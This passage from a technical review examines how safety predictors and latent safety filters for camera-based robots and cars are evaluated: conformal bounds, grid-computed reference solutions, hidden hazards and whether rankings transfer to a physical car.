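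The guarantee is even less informative about a single run. Errors that cancel over thousands of unrelated cases don't cancel for a car that spends the whole run in the 0.6 half of the bin. A run can also pass through several bins, and each bin's bound can fail separately. If the failures are independent, all ten bounds hold only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A tester who wants all ten to hold with 95 per cent confidence can set α to 0.005 in each bin. With 200 samples, that means using the largest gap.

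Applying the bound even to fresh data from the same source requires an assumption that the theorem doesn't need. Step 2 draws its samples at random from a fixed list, so the theorem holds for that list even if all 6,000 cases came from one run. The bound carries over to fresh cases only if the list represents them well, which is more likely when it includes many independent runs. The Donkey Car's 10,000 or so images amount to only a few minutes of video, so they can hardly come from many independent runs. Its 98.5 per cent coverage is therefore weak evidence about a drive on another day.

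The sample size N also matters, because larger samples vary less and give a tighter bound. Consider a bin in which about half of the cases are safe and the predictor is off by 5 points. With samples of 1,000 drawn from 6,000 cases, the bound would hold for about 94 per cent of fresh batches of the same size, close to the guaranteed 95. With samples and batches of 100,000, it would hold for only about 65 per cent, because it would not account for the error in the 6,000 cases themselves. N is sensible in the racing-car settings, but a tester could make the bounds look much better by raising it without collecting new data.

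The guarantee no longer applies in a different environment. If a faster controller lowers the share of safe cases in the example bin from 82 to 60 per cent, the average error becomes 0.24 while the bound remains 0.04. Some conformal methods are built for shifted data, but this algorithm isn't.

### Do the ranges widen for unfamiliar situations?

Mao and colleagues currently rely on the conformal bounds to protect against unfamiliar trajectories. They argue that the predicted chance of safety will naturally reflect greater uncertainty in such cases, and that the resulting wider ranges will alert the controller.

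The algorithm gives little support for this. Its ten bounds are fixed before the machine starts running. A new image's predicted chance of safety determines its bin, and the bin determines the bound, so the range can widen only if the prediction falls in a bin that already had a larger bound.

For a well-calibrated predictor, most of the bound is sampling noise, which is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/1,000) for a bin where a share p of cases are safe. That gives 0.031 at 0.5, 0.019 at 0.9 and 0.006 at 0.99. If an unfamiliar bend makes the network less confident and its output falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the range widens by only about one percentage point on each side, so the fall in the prediction is a much stronger warning than the wider range.

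That warning depends on the network's confidence dropping, which may not happen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports that safety filters built on world models can confidently classify risky unfamiliar situations as safe. A safety predictor that did this would output something like 0.99, which would put the image in the top bin. The bound there is often the smallest, so a badly wrong prediction could get the narrowest range.

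The reported coverage doesn't test the claim either, because the test cases come from a random split of the same data. A direct test would measure coverage on trajectories from a new track or controller and check whether the ranges had widened. Seo and colleagues use a separate signal, the world model's *epistemic* uncertainty, which is the part due to missing training data. They use conformal prediction to set the threshold above which a forecast counts as unfamiliar. Unlike the ten fixed bounds, this signal can respond to the new image even when the predicted chance of safety stays high.

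### Bounding the forecast instead of the probability

A conformal bound can also apply to an earlier step, the world model's forecast. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that plans its actions from camera images. Its method, SLS², bounds the error in each forecast and then looks for a plan that stays safe despite errors within that bound.

The latent state s contains the compressed image and its recent change, which plays the role of a velocity. A network f forecasts the next latent state from s and the action u. On held-out transitions, Nath and colleagues measure the forecast error e and calculate a score

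r = eᵀ Σ(s, u)⁻¹ e,

where a second network supplies the matrix Σ, which describes how large the error tends to be in each direction. Ranking the scores gives a threshold q, and all errors with r ≤ q form an ellipsoid around the forecast. The ellipsoid is larger in situations where Σ is larger, so this bound can adapt to the situation, as far as the second network recognises the difficult ones.

The planner carries these ellipsoids forward through time to form a tube around the planned path, and it accepts only plans whose whole tube stays within the safe region. To make the guarantee cover all T steps, Nath and colleagues divide the allowed failure rate δ by T. With 15 steps and δ = 0.05, each step may fail with probability 1/300, which requires at least 299 calibration transitions. The chance that any of the 15 forecasts leaves its ellipsoid is then at most 5 per cent. This guarantee covers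 every step of a run, whereas the bound on the safety chance covers only the average of a group at step k.

The planner also needs to know which latent states are safe. Nath and colleagues train a constraint checker to give safe images positive scores and unsafe images negative scores. They run it on held-out unsafe images and raise the threshold for "safe" until only a share δ of them would pass. This sets an upper limit on the rate of false positives (unsafe images classified as safe).

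The tests of SLS² used about 35 starting positions and goals per task. In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. SLS² kept the gripper below this limit in 94 per cent of trials, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for the same planner without the tubes. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. SLS² was safe in 100 per cent of trials, and the planner without tubes in 69 to 78 per cent. In a third, simpler task, both were safe in every trial. The tubes clearly help in the first two tasks, but after 35 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

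The guarantee assumes that the forecast errors during planned motion are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that their order carries no information. But the planner chooses where the robot goes, and it may choose places that are rare in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues vary starts and goals during data collection and keep the tube within a region that contains most of the calibration data, which reduces this risk but does not make the errors exchangeable.

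The theorem also covers only the forecasts, so a plan can stay inside its tube and still be unsafe because the checker misjudged a state. The checker's own limit applies to a randomly chosen unsafe image, but a planner looking for the shortest route may tend to choose the states that the checker wrongly passes. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) describes a similar danger near the edge of the safe region, where a slightly optimistic prediction can make an unsafe manoeuvre look acceptable. Its method translates the latent forecast back into physical motion, calibrates the error of that whole chain over several horizons, and checks the physical constraint directly. This removes the learned yes-or-no judgement about safety, but it works only if the constraint can be written in terms of distances and shapes.

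## Checking a predictor against a computed answer

The scores and bounds so far all come from recorded runs. These runs cover only the states that some controller visited, and a crash doesn't show that every other controller would also have failed. On the smallest tasks, a computer can work out whether any controller could still avoid failure from each point on a fine grid of states. Road tests can't provide this, because the full state of a car in traffic has far too many variables and its equations of motion are only roughly known.

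### Computing the answer

With position (p, q), heading θ and a time step of 0.05 seconds, the Dubins car that Nakamura and colleagues use moves according to

p′ = p + 0.05 cos θ,  q′ = q + 0.05 sin θ,  θ′ = θ + 0.05u,

where u is one of the three steering commands. Each step moves the car 5 centimetres and turns it by at most 3.6 degrees. With the origin at the centre of the disc, whose radius is 0.5 metres, the safety margin is ℓ = p² + q² − 0.25.

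To solve the recursion for V, the computer starts with V = ℓ at every grid point and then sweeps through the grid repeatedly. At each point, it looks up V for the three states the car could reach next, interpolating between grid points, and keeps the largest value. The new V is the smaller of that value and the present margin. After n sweeps, V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have over the next n steps if it steers as well as possible. The sweeps stop when the values no longer change. The points with negative V then form the unsafe set, the states from which failure is unavoidable.

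Suppose a car at (−0.8, 0) points straight at the centre of the disc. In the picture, the car is 30 centimetres from the disc's edge, and the margin is +0.39. V is still just above zero after six sweeps and turns negative in the seventh, because even with the hardest possible turn the car is inside the disc at the seventh step, 0.35 seconds from now. That path comes within about 31 centimetres of the centre, so V settles at −0.15. A car in the same place with a heading of 90 degrees drives away from the disc, and its V stays at +0.39.

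A predictor like those Mao and colleagues built judges one particular controller, so it needs a different reference, which is easier to compute. One runs that controller for k steps from every grid point and records whether the final state is safe. A weighted average of these results over the states that fit the images gives the correct probability that the final state is safe. Mao and colleagues instead scored their predictors on sampled windows, and the grid comparisons below are all of safety filters.

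### A safety filter trained on images

A *latent safety filter* replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from the latent state of a world model. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 2,000 runs with random steering and trained a world model on them. Its latent state has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid. A small classifier trained on the simulator's safety labels replaces ℓ. A reinforcement learning algorithm then learns V from imagined driving, where the world model predicts the next latent state after each action. Each imagined run starts from a real observation and ends after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data.

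The learned recursion also includes a discount factor γ, slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over u of E[V(z′)] }.

Here z is the latent state and z′ is the forecast of the next state. The discount guarantees that the equation has a single solution, but it also gives distant failures slightly less weight.

Nakamura and colleagues also trained a second filter with the same algorithm but gave it the true state, equations and margin. Any difference between the two filters should therefore come from the world model and the learned classifier, while errors they share can come from the learning algorithm. The percentages below are calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect verdicts over the whole grid.

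| Filter | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | F1 score | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.987 | 246 of 250 |
| Images and heading | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.984 | 240 of 250 |

The last column tests the steering that each filter would use when it takes over, since a filter can recognise danger accurately and still steer badly. Perfect steering avoids the disc from all 250 starting states, so every crash is an error of the filter. The image-based filter crashed from ten of these states.

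The image-based filter makes fewer dangerous errors in its verdicts than the filter with the true state. Images can't contain more information than the state, so the likely reason is that the two networks placed the boundary slightly differently. By the geometry of the turning circle, the unsafe region for any one heading covers about 1.1 square metres and has an edge about 3.9 metres long. An error of 5 per cent of that area, spread evenly along the edge, is a shift of 1.4 centimetres, and an error of 1.4 per cent is a shift of 4 millimetres. One pixel is about 1.6 centimetres wide if the image just fits the 2-metre arena. A reference grid with 100 points per axis would have a spacing of 2 centimetres, so the ranking of the two filters means little.

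The filter had to learn the part of the unsafe region outside the disc, which covers about 0.32 square metres, or 29 per cent of the region. A monitor that recognised only cars already inside the disc would therefore call 29 per cent of unsafe states safe. Its F1 score would still be about 0.96, because 78 per cent of the grid states are safe. The error rate of 1.4 per cent is much better evidence than the F1 score that the filter identifies unsafe states before the car enters the disc.

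The grid also shows how gaps in the training data distort a filter. Nakamura and colleagues trained another world model on runs in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error makes the filter too cautious, but other gaps could make it classify unsafe states as safe. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a filter can protect only against failures its world model can predict, so the data must include some unsafe behaviour.

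### What remains measurable without a reference

Nakamura and colleagues also tested their method on two manipulation tasks, where there is no grid solution. In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent, and the arm lifted the green block in the other 80 per cent. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the filter raised an alarm at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at the end. In a hardware test, a real arm picked up an open bag of sweets under a deliberately poor controller, and the filter reduced spills from 11 to 4 in 15 runs.

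These results show that the filter helps, but not how many of the 20 per cent were avoidable. If the blocks still fall, the filter may have classified a state as safe when failure was already unavoidable, detected the danger but steered badly, or started from a position that no steering could rescue. On the Dubins car, the grid distinguishes these cases. It also identifies unnecessary interventions, which are hard to spot in an ordinary run because the run doesn't show what would have happened without them.

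### When the motion itself is uncertain

The Dubins car in these tests always follows its steering command. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) adds disturbances that the filter cannot observe. In one version, the steering command randomly changes sign, so a command to turn left may turn the car right. In another, a disturbance pushes the car at up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. The paper also changes the disc's radius to 0.25 metres.

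The reference changes too. Its recursion assumes the worst disturbance d at every step:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Seo and Bajcsy computed this on a grid with 50 points per state variable, or 125,000 states. An ordinary latent safety filter classified 13.0 per cent of unsafe states as safe in the first version and 33.7 per cent in the second. (Their table counts "unsafe" as positive, so it lists these figures as false negative rates.) Some of these errors arise because the filter and the grid computation define safety differently. The filter averages over the next states its world model predicts are likely, so it can classify a state as safe even if it would lead to failure when every disturbance is adverse.

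The paper's own method, LUCID, trains the filter against an adversary that can alter the world model's forecasts. Without limits, the adversary could produce impossible motions and make everything look dangerous, so it must keep each altered forecast close to the original and avoid latent states unlike those in the training data. Conformal prediction sets both limits from 1,000 held-out runs. LUCID misclassified 4.6 and 6.6 per cent of unsafe states as safe. Its false alarms rose from under 1 per cent of safe states to only 3.7 and 2.3 per cent.

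A simpler alternative, which samples ten forecasts and uses the worst, missed even fewer unsafe states in both versions. But under the second disturbance it wrongly classified 16.2 per cent of safe states as unsafe. Without the grid, a tester could easily mistake this overcautious method for a better filter.

### A constraint chosen at run time

Each of these filters has a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify what to avoid with an image while the machine is running. For the Dubins car, the image is 128 by 128 pixels and shows the car at some position. The forbidden region is a disc of radius 0.5 metres around that position.

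The filter encodes the picture as a latent state and measures how similar the car's current latent state is to it. Similarity was a poor measure of distance in the world model's own latent space, so a small extra network, the *projector*, first converts both latent states into a form in which similarity reflects distance. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on the car's true positions. To train the filter, they drew random observations from the 4,000 recorded runs and treated each as something to avoid.

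A threshold then determines when two images count as too similar. Agrawal and colleagues labelled pairs of held-out images as similar if the cars in them were within 0.5 metres of each other, and used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should miss at most 0.5 per cent of similar pairs. They checked the filter against grid solutions for 50 constraint images and tested its steering from 250 safe starting states.

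| Filter | Input | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disc | True state | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
| Any disc | True state | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Fixed disc | Images | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| Any disc (AnySafe) | Images | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| Any disc, no projector | Images | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

AnySafe misses twice as many unsafe states as the image-based filter for a fixed disc, which seems a moderate drawback given that AnySafe allows the disc to be moved. Agrawal and colleagues call the performance comparable, and the F1 scores are close, at 0.971 against 0.980. But F1 can stay high here even when a predictor misses many unsafe states. The version without the projector classifies nearly half of all unsafe states as safe and still has an F1 of 0.933.

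The conformal threshold does not prevent these misses. Its 0.5 per cent limit applies to recognising that the car is near the forbidden position, while the 8.2 per cent includes states from which the car cannot avoid reaching that position. Agrawal and colleagues assume the learned V is nearly exact when they apply the threshold to it, and the grid shows how accurate it is.

The third row shows results for the method of Nakamura and colleagues on almost the same task. It kept the car safe on 90.8 per cent of starts, compared with 96 per cent in their own test. The newer test has continuous steering, a larger arena and a different learning algorithm. These changes evidently affect the result as much as using images instead of the true state, so a gap of a few percentage points between papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

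One variant of the filter received only the projector's output instead of the full latent state, and it kept the car safe from only 50.4 per cent of starts. The projector had learned to represent the car's position but not its heading, so the filter could not distinguish a car about to crash from one driving past.

### When safe and unsafe states share a latent state

If an encoder maps a safe physical state and an unsafe one to the same latent state, any filter that works from the latent state must treat them alike. It will therefore get one of them wrong, however well it is trained.

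*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which a world model forecasts the latent state without error while the system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The system has two variables, and the encoder keeps only the first. The second grows exponentially and makes the system less safe but never affects the first, so no monitor that uses only latent states and actions can detect the danger. The paper also shows that, in less extreme cases, the true safety margin can be lower than the margin guaranteed in latent space by an amount due to forecast error plus the *fibre defect*, the largest drop in safety among states that share a latent state. If the hidden variable decays on its own, the defect stays finite and a filter can allow for it. In tests on learned cart-pole encoders, the fibre defect indicated which encoders gave a useful guarantee,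 but the forecast error did not.

Calculating the fibre defect requires the true state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. Two recorded images almost never have the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

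Suppose 1,000 safe and 200 unsafe actions fall into three cells.

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 5 |
| C | 200 | 195 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action must refuse all of B and C. These cells contain 500 of the 1,000 safe actions, so the overlap is 50 per cent. The general proof uses the same count, because the filter must refuse every action in any cell that contains an unsafe one. The measure is strict, since a filter that could accept the five unsafe actions in B would refuse only 20 per cent of safe actions.

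Mootz and colleagues tested three ways of building the latent state in a single environment, a simulated U-shaped maze in which a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block is placed at random in the maze. Only the 64 by 64 pixel camera images show the block; the other inputs are the ball's position and velocity. An action consists of five pushes and counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. This is stricter than the recursion for V, because a ball that could avoid a collision only by swerving counts as unsafe.

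The first design uses the world model's latent state as it is. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. Each filter is a small classifier whose threshold should let through at most 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

| | World model's latent | Trained jointly with labels | Separate safety encoder |
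|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter, and the share of runs that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37 to 6 per cent. The other two filters stopped the ball so often that it missed most goals.

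The overlap is a strict lower limit only for a filter that makes one decision for each cell, or group of latent states. These filters are trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell, so they refuse only about 30 per cent of safe actions on latents with an overlap above 94 per cent. The overlap also depends on the number of cells. With 200 cells instead of 100, the overlaps fall to about 85, 80 and 37 per cent.

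Refusals also depend on how well each classifier learned its task. The same small classifier refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions when it received the full true state, more than with the separate encoder, even though the true state includes the block. Better evidence that the world model's latent lacks the block comes from 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter on the separate encoder got 86 per cent of the pairs right. The world model's encoder had dropped the block even though the images showed it, so a different encoder could recover it, which would not be possible for a hazard that the camera does not show.

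This is why, in the third row of the table, the filter on the world model's latent meets its 2 per cent limit over all unsafe actions, most of which involve walls, but still lets through 15 per cent of those in which the block is the only danger. Mootz and colleagues used only one maze and one world model, so they can't show how common this is, but the same count would work on recorded data from any of the tasks in earlier sections.

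### Replacing the camera with a network

A grid gives exact answers only at its points. Geng and colleagues compute answers for whole boxes of starting states, and for the controller actually in use. They have no equation for the camera, so they train a network to generate the 96 by 96 pixel image from the physical state. They call this network a deterministic world model because one state always produces the same image. Earlier substitutes for the camera also had random inputs, so a proof had to cover every value those inputs could take, including values that produced images the camera never would.

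The network can get some pixels wrong as long as the controller reacts to the drawn image as it would to the real one. Training therefore gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action and adds a penalty when the two images lead to different actions. On MountainCar, this penalty reduced the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018, although the images became slightly less accurate.

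With the network in place of the camera, every part of the loop is a known function, so a verifier can use reachability analysis. It follows a box of starting states through 20 steps, computing an interval of possible actions and a box of possible next states at each step. If all the boxes meet the requirement, the whole starting box satisfies it. If no possible path meets the requirement, the whole starting box violates it. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and the verifier splits the starting box and tries again. For the cart and pole, splitting along the cart's velocity often helps, because velocity has little direct effect on the requirement but changes where the cart appears in later images.

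| Task | Average deviation from the loop with the original images | Starting states settled | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.07% | 99.0% | 400 s |
| Pendulum | 0.08% | 95.7% | 400 s |
| CartPole | 0.80% | 91.8% | 800 s |
| CARLA braking | 4.45% | 44.4% | 800 s |

The deviations are percentages of each state variable's range. "Settled" includes boxes that provably violate the requirement, so the 91.8 per cent for the cart pole is not the share of safe starts. Each starting set is small. In the cart pole task, the pole begins between 3.4 and 6.9 degrees from vertical, well inside the 12-degree limit.

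The proof covers the control loop that uses the drawn images. If the proof settles a box of starting states, every path of that loop from the box has the stated property, including paths from the infinitely many states between grid points. A learned safety predictor could be compared directly with these results, since both address whether the controller will keep the machine safe over a fixed number of steps.

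The proof does not cover the real camera. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they check the network's accuracy only by measuring average errors on test images and runs. A proof about the original loop would need a bound ε on how much the controller's actions on the drawn and original images can differ in any state the machine can reach. The verifier could then widen each action interval by ε. An average error would not be enough, because a single state with a badly drawn image may cause a crash.

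Even the average action error can matter in the braking task, where it is 0.025 on a scale from no braking to full braking. At the brake strengths tested, this changes the deceleration by about 0.23 metres per second squared. If the error always went the same way, the car's position could be off by up to half a metre after two seconds. The car must stop within 3.5 metres of the vehicle ahead without touching it. The "real camera" in these tests is the simulator's own graphics or stored CARLA images, so a proof that closed this gap would not apply to a camera on a physical car.

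## What the simple tasks leave out

A grid solution or a proof settles a question about the cart pole, but its relevance to a car in traffic depends on which difficulties of traffic the task leaves out.

### Simplifications and the inferences they block

The safety property φ labels a single moment as either safe or unsafe. A racing car just over the edge of the track and one that has spun into the middle of the field both get a 0, so a good score doesn't show that a predictor can distinguish minor violations from serious ones. φ also can't express rules about order or duration, such as stopping before a junction or spending at most three seconds in the oncoming lane.

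The track has no other road users, so the car's future depends only on its own state, its controller and the road. A pedestrian at the kerb adds uncertainty that no camera can remove, because someone waiting and someone about to step out can look the same. If one in 1,000 such pedestrians steps out, the correct probability of safety stays near 0.999 until the pedestrian visibly moves. Other drivers also react to the car, so their behaviour depends partly on the controller whose safety the predictor estimates. Scores from an empty track do not show how well a predictor handles either problem.

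The racing car is always drawn cleanly, from above and in the same place, so a rule that averages a few pixels can judge its safety. A predictor that uses a road car's camera has to detect hazards among shadows, reflections and parked vehicles. An encoder can lose the hazard even in a clean picture. The world model that Mootz and colleagues tested dropped the block from its latent state in a nearly empty maze. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant background detail used up a world model's capacity or disrupted its performance. Success on simple drawings therefore doesn't show that a predictor will detect a small hazard in a busy scene.

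The controllers in these tests fail often, and mostly in ordinary situations, so the tests can't show how well a predictor will work on a good controller. Suppose 95 per cent of a controller's failures come from taking bends too fast, and a predictor catches nine in ten of those but none of the others. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of failures it misses, is 14.5 per cent. If engineers then fix the cornering, only the other failures remain and the FPR rises to 100 per cent, although the predictor hasn't changed.

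The longest prediction horizons tested on these tasks are about four seconds. A lorry travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs five seconds to stop, so a fallback controller that brings it to a halt may need a longer warning. Scores on the racing car task also fall steeply as the horizon grows from one to four seconds.

The last simplification is that safety is visible. A picture of the racing car, the cart pole or the Dubins car shows whether it is safe at that moment. Mao and colleagues restrict their method to systems of this kind and give a counterexample, an aircraft whose structural integrity depends on stresses inside its components. Cameras and range sensors don't show those stresses, so good scores on visible hazards are little evidence that a predictor could anticipate structural failure.

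### Hazards the camera cannot show

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an earlier version of their paper on estimation and prediction gaps, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a small simulated task to test how a safety filter handles a hidden hazard. A vehicle drives on a plane with a circular hot plate in the middle. The vehicle heats up on the plate, cools twice as fast off it, and fails when its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cold vehicle at rest in the centre can leave the plate in about 0.75 seconds, well before it overheats.

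Two simulated cameras, one infrared and one colour, recorded 4,000 runs with random commands. The infrared camera shows the vehicle's heat as brightness, but the colour camera doesn't show that the vehicle has burnt until it leaves the plate. Kim and colleagues then trained one latent safety filter on colour images alone and another on both kinds of image.

The filter with both cameras drove the vehicle off the plate in time, but the filter with only the colour camera kept it there, and the vehicle burned. The colour images show evidence of failure only after a vehicle has left the plate, so leaving appeared more dangerous than staying.

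This was hard to see from the ordinary scores. When the colour-only world model forecast 16 steps ahead, its safety predictions had an F1 score of 0.927 and an FPR of about 4 per cent. Every racing-car predictor in the 2025 tests by Mao and colleagues had a higher FPR, although the tasks differ. The scores came from random driving, so they don't show how the filter will behave once it is in control.

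A better warning came from measuring how much an image reveals about the safety label. The measure is

I(Y; X) / H(Y), where I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the image X is known. The ratio is 0 if the image gives no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. Kim and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output, which gives a lower bound because a better classifier might extract more information. The colour images removed 18 per cent of the uncertainty and the infrared images 91 per cent. Classification accuracy was 86 per cent for the colour images and 98 per cent for the infrared images, which makes the colour images look far more adequate than they are.

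Kim and colleagues found the same behaviour in a physical robot. An arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. They ran 20 trials with each of three filters. The third received only colour images, but its world model had learned to reconstruct infrared images from them during training.

| Filter | Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | Infrared brightness at intervention (limit 0.75) |
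|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour only, infrared during training | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

Through training with infrared, the third filter learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not learn when to lift because the colour images still contained little information about the temperature (a ratio of 0.15). It therefore acted at widely varying temperatures, usually earlier than necessary.

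In another experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was full of rice or empty. One world model had only a camera, while the other also had a touch sensor in the gripper. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to set each model's alarm threshold so that the alarm would miss about 12 per cent of spills. For the model with touch, the threshold was a predicted spill probability of 0.24. The camera-only model's threshold had to be 0.02 because it had given some real spills very low probabilities.

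With a full bottle, both systems let the robot pour in 14 per cent of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the system with touch allowed it in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only system in 18 per cent. The camera-only system therefore behaved almost the same whether the bottle was full or empty. Calibration limited its spills but could not make up for the missing information about whether the bottle was full, so the system blocked most harmless pours.

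Whether caution can make up for a hidden quantity depends on how that quantity behaves. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues analyse a system with a visible variable x₁, which the controller sets, and a hidden variable x₂ that changes at the rate

ẋ₂ = b x₁ − a x₂.

The system is safe while (1 − x₁) − ℓx₂ is at least 0. As an example, let b = 1, a = 2 and ℓ = 0.5. If x₁ stays between 0 and 0.8 and x₂ starts between 0 and 0.4, x₂ never exceeds 0.4. The margin is then at least 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so a filter that receives only x₁ can keep the system safe by limiting x₁ to 0.8 instead of 1. If a is negative, a positive x₂ grows exponentially even when x₁ is 0, so no limit on x₁ is low enough to keep the system safe. An aircraft part that heats up under load and cools afterwards resembles the first case. A fatigue crack that grows faster as it lengthens is closer to the second, and requires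 an inspection or another sensor.

### What different claims need

The weakest claim a simple task can support is that a method can work. One convincing success is enough to show this for that task, as with the image-based filter of Nakamura and colleagues on the Dubins car. Extending the claim requires a success on a task that includes the difficulty the simple one leaves out. The wax experiment, for example, showed on a physical robot that extra sensors during training can help a filter that later has only a colour camera.

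Measuring an error rate for the intended use requires cases from that use, with the actual controller, camera and surroundings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the FPR is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 independent unsafe cases with no errors. The racing car task can produce that many in minutes, but they establish the rate only for that task.

A guarantee applies only when its assumptions hold in use. Mao and colleagues assume, among other things, that runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues face a similar limit because they calibrated their filters on data from random actions, while a planner chooses its actions deliberately. They leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work. Their maze also shows that a guarantee can hold on average but fail for a particular hazard, in this case the block.

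Wang and colleagues propose a template for stating such results that covers the operating conditions, what the method changes, the measure and test data, and the furthest consequence the test demonstrated, whether in the model, its plans, its executed behaviour or its long-term operation. For the racing car, the statement would be roughly that, with deep Q-network controllers and simulated images, the VQ-Transformer raised the F1 score at 180 steps from 75.1 to 79.0 on a random split of the data, and that the test showed this effect only for the model's predictions. The predictor had not been connected to a fallback controller, so the result is not evidence that it prevents crashes.

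Two methods might keep their order on another task even if both scores change, but the order can depend on how the filters are set even within one task. When Mootz and colleagues allowed their three filters to miss 2 per cent of unsafe actions, the one with a separate safety encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. When they allowed 20 per cent, all three refused about 4 per cent of safe actions.

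### Do rankings carry over to a physical car?

The 2025 scores allow a small test of this, because Mao and colleagues tried the same eight predictors on two simulated tasks and the physical Donkey Car. The table ranks the predictors by F1 score at each task's longest horizon, with 1 as the best and tied predictors sharing the average of their ranks. The last two columns give the squared difference between each simulated rank and the Donkey Car rank.

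| Predictor | Racing car | Cart pole | Donkey Car | d², racing car | d², cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic CNN | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.25 | 0 |
| Monolithic LSTM | 3 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 0 |
| Monolithic BiLSTM | 2 | 7 | 7 | 25 | 0 |
| Monolithic Transformer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Composite LSTM | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Composite BiLSTM | 8 | 6 | 3 | 25 | 9 |
| Composite Transformer | 7 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 12.25 |
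| Composite VQ-Transformer | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Sum | | | | 99.5 | 24.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. With ties, it is

ρ = (S₁ + S₂ − Σd²) / (2√(S₁S₂)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared distances of the ranks in each ranking from their mean of 4.5. S is 42 for eight ranks without ties and 41.5 with one tied pair. The correlations with the Donkey Car are therefore

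- racing car: (42 + 41.5 − 99.5) / (2√(42 × 41.5)) = −0.19
- cart pole: (41.5 + 41.5 − 24.5) / (2 × 41.5) = 0.70

Eight predictors are too few to show whether the cart pole or the racing car is the better guide to the physical car. The cart pole's ranking of the predictors matches the physical car's fairly well and the racing car's does not, even though the racing car looks much more like the physical car. But if two rankings of eight were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from 0 as the cart pole's 0.70 about 6 per cent of the time. The rough 95 per cent ranges for the two correlations, 0 to 0.9 for the cart pole and −0.8 to 0.6 for the racing car, also overlap widely.

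The ranks also don't show how close some of the scores are. On the racing car, the predictors ranked second to sixth scored within 1.5 points of each other, so retraining them could easily change their order. Both ties involve the monolithic CNN, whose scores are doubtful, but leaving it out changes the correlations only slightly, to −0.18 and 0.64.

The choice of horizon matters far more.

| Horizon | Racing car and Donkey Car | Cart pole and Donkey Car |
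|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Middle | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Longest | −0.19 | 0.70 |

The racing car is the better guide at the shortest horizon, and neither task is useful at the middle one. These numbers all come from one research group's table, which gives a single score per predictor with no repeated training runs. They give no reason to assume that rankings carry over, though they don't show that rankings fail to. A proper test would train many predictors several times each and compare them on several physical machines.

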